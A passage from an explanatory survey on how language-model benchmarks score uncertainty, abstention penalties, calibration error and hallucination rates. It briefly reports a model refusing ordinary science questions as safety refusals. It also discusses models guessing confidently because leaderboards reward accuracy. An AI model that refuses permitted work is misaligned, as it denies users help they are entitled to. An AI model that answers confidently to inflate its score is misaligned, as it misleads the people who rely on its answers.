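The fourth method lets the model decline to answer. A right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $L$ points. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, answering earns on average

$$p - L(1-p),$$

which is above zero only if

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

The table gives this threshold for several penalties. It also shows the scores of two imaginary models on 100 questions. Model A answers every question and gets 55 right. Model B declines 40 questions and gets 50 of the other 60 right.

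| Penalty $L$ | Answering pays above | Average score for an answer with a 60% chance | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 | 55 | 50 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | 10 | 40 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | −80 | 20 |
| 4 | 80% | −1.00 | −125 | 10 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 | −350 | −40 |

Model A scores higher with no penalty, which is ordinary accuracy, but model B scores higher at each of the other penalties. At a penalty of 9, both models would have scored higher by declining every question.

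The Brier score is closely related to these rules. Let $t$ be the threshold $L/(1+L)$, and multiply the points by $1-t$, so that a right answer earns $1-t$ and a wrong one costs $t$. Suppose a model answers whenever its confidence $q$ is above $t$. If its answer is wrong, it loses $t$ points at every threshold below $q$. Twice the average loss over all thresholds is then

$$2\int_0^q t\,dt = q^2,$$

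which is the Brier score for a wrong answer. If the answer is right, the model misses out on $1-t$ points at every threshold above $q$, and the same calculation gives $(1-q)^2$. The Brier score therefore summarizes performance over all possible penalties. It suits a public benchmark whose readers face different costs, whereas a fixed penalty suits an application where the cost of an error is known.

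An evaluator who uses a penalty must also decide whether to tell the model. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) scores retrieval products with a penalty of 4 but doesn't tell them the rule, in order to measure how they behave as sold. A product could therefore do badly even if it would decline more often when told that errors are penalized. Testing whether a model can adjust to the penalty requires stating the rule.

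### The case against accuracy-only scoring

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models keep producing confident falsehoods partly because benchmarks reward guessing. Under accuracy scoring, a guess with even a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so declining is never the best choice. A model that always guesses therefore ranks above one that has the same knowledge but answers "I don't know" when unsure.

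Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and the programming test SWE-bench. Nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its grading scale might still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer containing a false statement. They conclude that more hallucination tests won't help much while the main leaderboards keep rewarding guesses.

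"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes keeping the existing questions and stating a confidence threshold and a penalty for wrong answers in each prompt. (One of its examples pairs a 75% threshold with a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that follows these instructions at several thresholds shows what the paper calls behavioral calibration. The model has to choose sensibly between answering and declining, but it doesn't have to state a probability.

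*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it answered nearly everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

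They also had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer each question twice and then judge whether the two answers agreed. If they did, the model gave its first answer, and otherwise it declined to answer. With the ordinary prompt, this precaution reduced both errors and accuracy in every model, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the precaution improved every model's score at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. At a penalty of 0, however, the procedure was different, because the model picked the better of its two answers and never declined. The precaution takes about three times as many calls to the model. Without it, all four models had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so they answered too often even when told the penalty for an error.

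The mathematical point about guessing is beyond dispute, but the claim that leaderboards cause hallucinations is harder to establish. The SimpleQA experiment shows which methods a developer would choose under each score, but it didn't involve training models under different scores and comparing them. Damani and colleagues' experiments do support the mechanism, since RLVR also gives no credit for declining to answer and left their model badly overconfident.

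Penalties are also open to practical objections. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" are incomplete categories, since errors differ in seriousness and a model can hedge or ask a question. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that exact matching can also reject a valid answer because the answer key doesn't list it. At a penalty of 9, each such rejection turns a one-point gain into a nine-point loss. If the key rejected one valid answer in ten, even a model that was always right would average zero.

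### Stated confidence in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam reports uncertainty in a separate column. Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety built this set of 2,500 expert-level questions because leading models had scored above 90% on tests such as MMLU, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Evaluators prompt each model for a final answer and its confidence in that answer, so they can test closed models without access to the probabilities the models assign to the answer options.

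Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard reports root-mean-square calibration error, the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy across bins. Squaring gives large gaps more weight than they have in ECE, so the result is never lower than ECE with the same bins. The leaderboard ranks models only by accuracy.

The table shows three models from spring 2026, as listed in *Humanity's Last Exam*, an encyclopedia article on the test. The last column is a calculation of the approximate error each model would have if it were 100% confident in every answer.

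| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) | Error if always certain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4 | 51 | 54 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3 | 38 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2 | 47 | 64 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was almost as badly calibrated as a model that always reports 100% confidence. The entry just above it on the leaderboard has nearly the same accuracy, 46.5%, but a calibration error of only 20, so its average confidence was at most about 67%. Accuracy alone doesn't show this difference between the two models.

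Calibration error has fallen since the test's release, when it was above 80% and accuracy was below 10%. The highest accuracy on the leaderboard is now 54.8%, with a calibration error of 39%. A model that was always certain would have an error of about 45% at that accuracy, so much of the improvement could come from better answers rather than better judgment of those answers. This was the case for the stated confidence of Shen's small models.

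Scale Labs gives a 95% interval for accuracy but not for calibration error. The newest entry, Claude Sonnet 5.5, is listed with an accuracy of 46.1% but without a calibration error figure. Calibration is also missing from HLE-Diamond, a refined version of the benchmark with 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* scores HLE-Diamond only on whether each answer is correct.

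### Counting abstentions in AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, measures abstention with a different benchmark. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is designed to test factual recall and whether a model declines to answer when it doesn't know. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so each wrong answer carries a penalty of 1.

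When AA-Omniscience launched in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). A year later, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* puts Claude Fable 5.2 first with 67. The October 2026 revision removed questions that models had largely mastered, so easier questions don't explain the rise. Scores on the public and private questions differ by only 0.2 points on average, so leaked answers are unlikely to explain it either.

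Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly. Its net score of 67 means that it gets about 12% wrong, and the remaining 9% are partial answers or refusals. The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all questions the model didn't get right. Claude Fable 5.2's rate is 12/21, or roughly 57%. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, at 4%.

Which of these models is more reliable depends on the cost of an error. With the same answers, Claude Fable 5.2 would score about 43 at a penalty of 3 and −29 at a penalty of 9. An imaginary model with 40% right answers and a 4% hallucination rate would score only 38 under the published rule, but 18 at a penalty of 9. (Claude might decline more questions if the prompt stated the higher penalty.)

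A model can easily get a low hallucination rate by declining to answer questions. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate at 8%, and before the revision, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* listed MiniCPM5-1B with the lowest, 1%. These results fit the argument in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, that a model doesn't need to be large to avoid hallucinations. But a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero and be useless, so the rate means little without the model's accuracy.

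Combining accuracy and hallucination rate in one index can also reward a model for declining questions it could answer correctly. Artificial Analysis gives accuracy a weight of 10% in its overall index and 1 minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. A model that declined everything would score 5 of these 15 points. Suppose another model gets 79% right and 12% wrong and declines 9%. It scores 7.90 + 2.14 = 10.04 points. If it then answers one more question in every hundred correctly instead of declining, its accuracy rises to 80%, but its hallucination rate rises from 57% to 60% because the 12% it gets wrong is divided by 20% instead of 21%. Its total falls to 10.00. The net score avoids this problem because another right answer always raises it.

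### Which questions the leading models can answer

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish parameter counts or base versions for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or the Gemini 4 models, so outsiders can't use these models to test how size affects uncertainty or to compare a model before and after fine-tuning. Effort settings change how long a model reasons, not how many parameters it has, so comparing them can't replace comparing models of different sizes.

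Researchers can test the effect of model size with open-weight models, the only ones Artificial Analysis includes in its charts of score against size. Comparisons between model families are still weak evidence of that effect. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, points out that on the overall index, Qwen 3.8, with 27 billion parameters, scored within one point of GLM-5.2, with 753 billion, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.7 trillion. Testing the effect of fine-tuning also requires the base version of the same model, which developers don't always release with the tuned version.

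The name of a closed model may not identify what the evaluator tested. Claude Fable 5 refuses some questions, and an optional setting passes these to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that accuracy on the science questions of GPQA Diamond was 93.18% with this fallback and 55.56% when safety refusals counted as wrong answers. The higher figure therefore describes the combined performance of two models. The refusal rate is not a measure of uncertainty in either case.

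### Error bars for penalized scores

Penalizing wrong answers makes scores noisier. For a model with 54.8% accuracy on 2,500 questions, chance variation in the choice of questions gives a 95% interval of about ±1.9 points, which matches the interval on the Humanity's Last Exam leaderboard. On AA-Omniscience v1.1, which uses each of its 3,000 questions once, a model with 79% right and 12% wrong would have an interval of about ±2.4 points at a penalty of 1 per wrong answer and about ±12 points at a penalty of 9.

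The three highest net scores, 67, 65 and 64, all belong to Claude Fable 5.2 at different effort settings, and the gaps between them are about the size of this error. Since all models answer the same questions, an evaluator can compare them more precisely by calculating the difference on each question and then the interval for the average difference. The usual way to get an interval for ECE is to resample the questions with replacement many times and recalculate ECE for each sample.

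### What to report

- Measure: Publish accuracy next to every uncertainty measure, and give the formula. For ECE, include the bins and whether it counts only top answers. State whether confidence comes from option probabilities, samples or the model's own words. For a penalty, give its size and say whether the prompt mentioned it.
- Coverage: For prediction sets, give the target coverage, the coverage achieved, and separate LAC and APS results. For tests that allow abstention, give the shares of right, wrong, partial and declined answers, so that readers can apply their own penalty.
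- Prompt: Publish the full text, the worked examples, the order of the options and the token used for each letter. If a second model judged the answers, name it and give its instructions.
- Template: Run tuned models with and without the chat template where possible, and show where the assistant's turn begins.
- Model version: Give the exact name and date, whether it is a base or tuned model, and any published parameter counts and training stages. Include the temperature, effort setting, tools and fallback model, and explain how refusals count.
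- Error bars: Give an interval for every column, including calibration. Show the variation between prompts and between data splits separately, and use paired differences to compare models.
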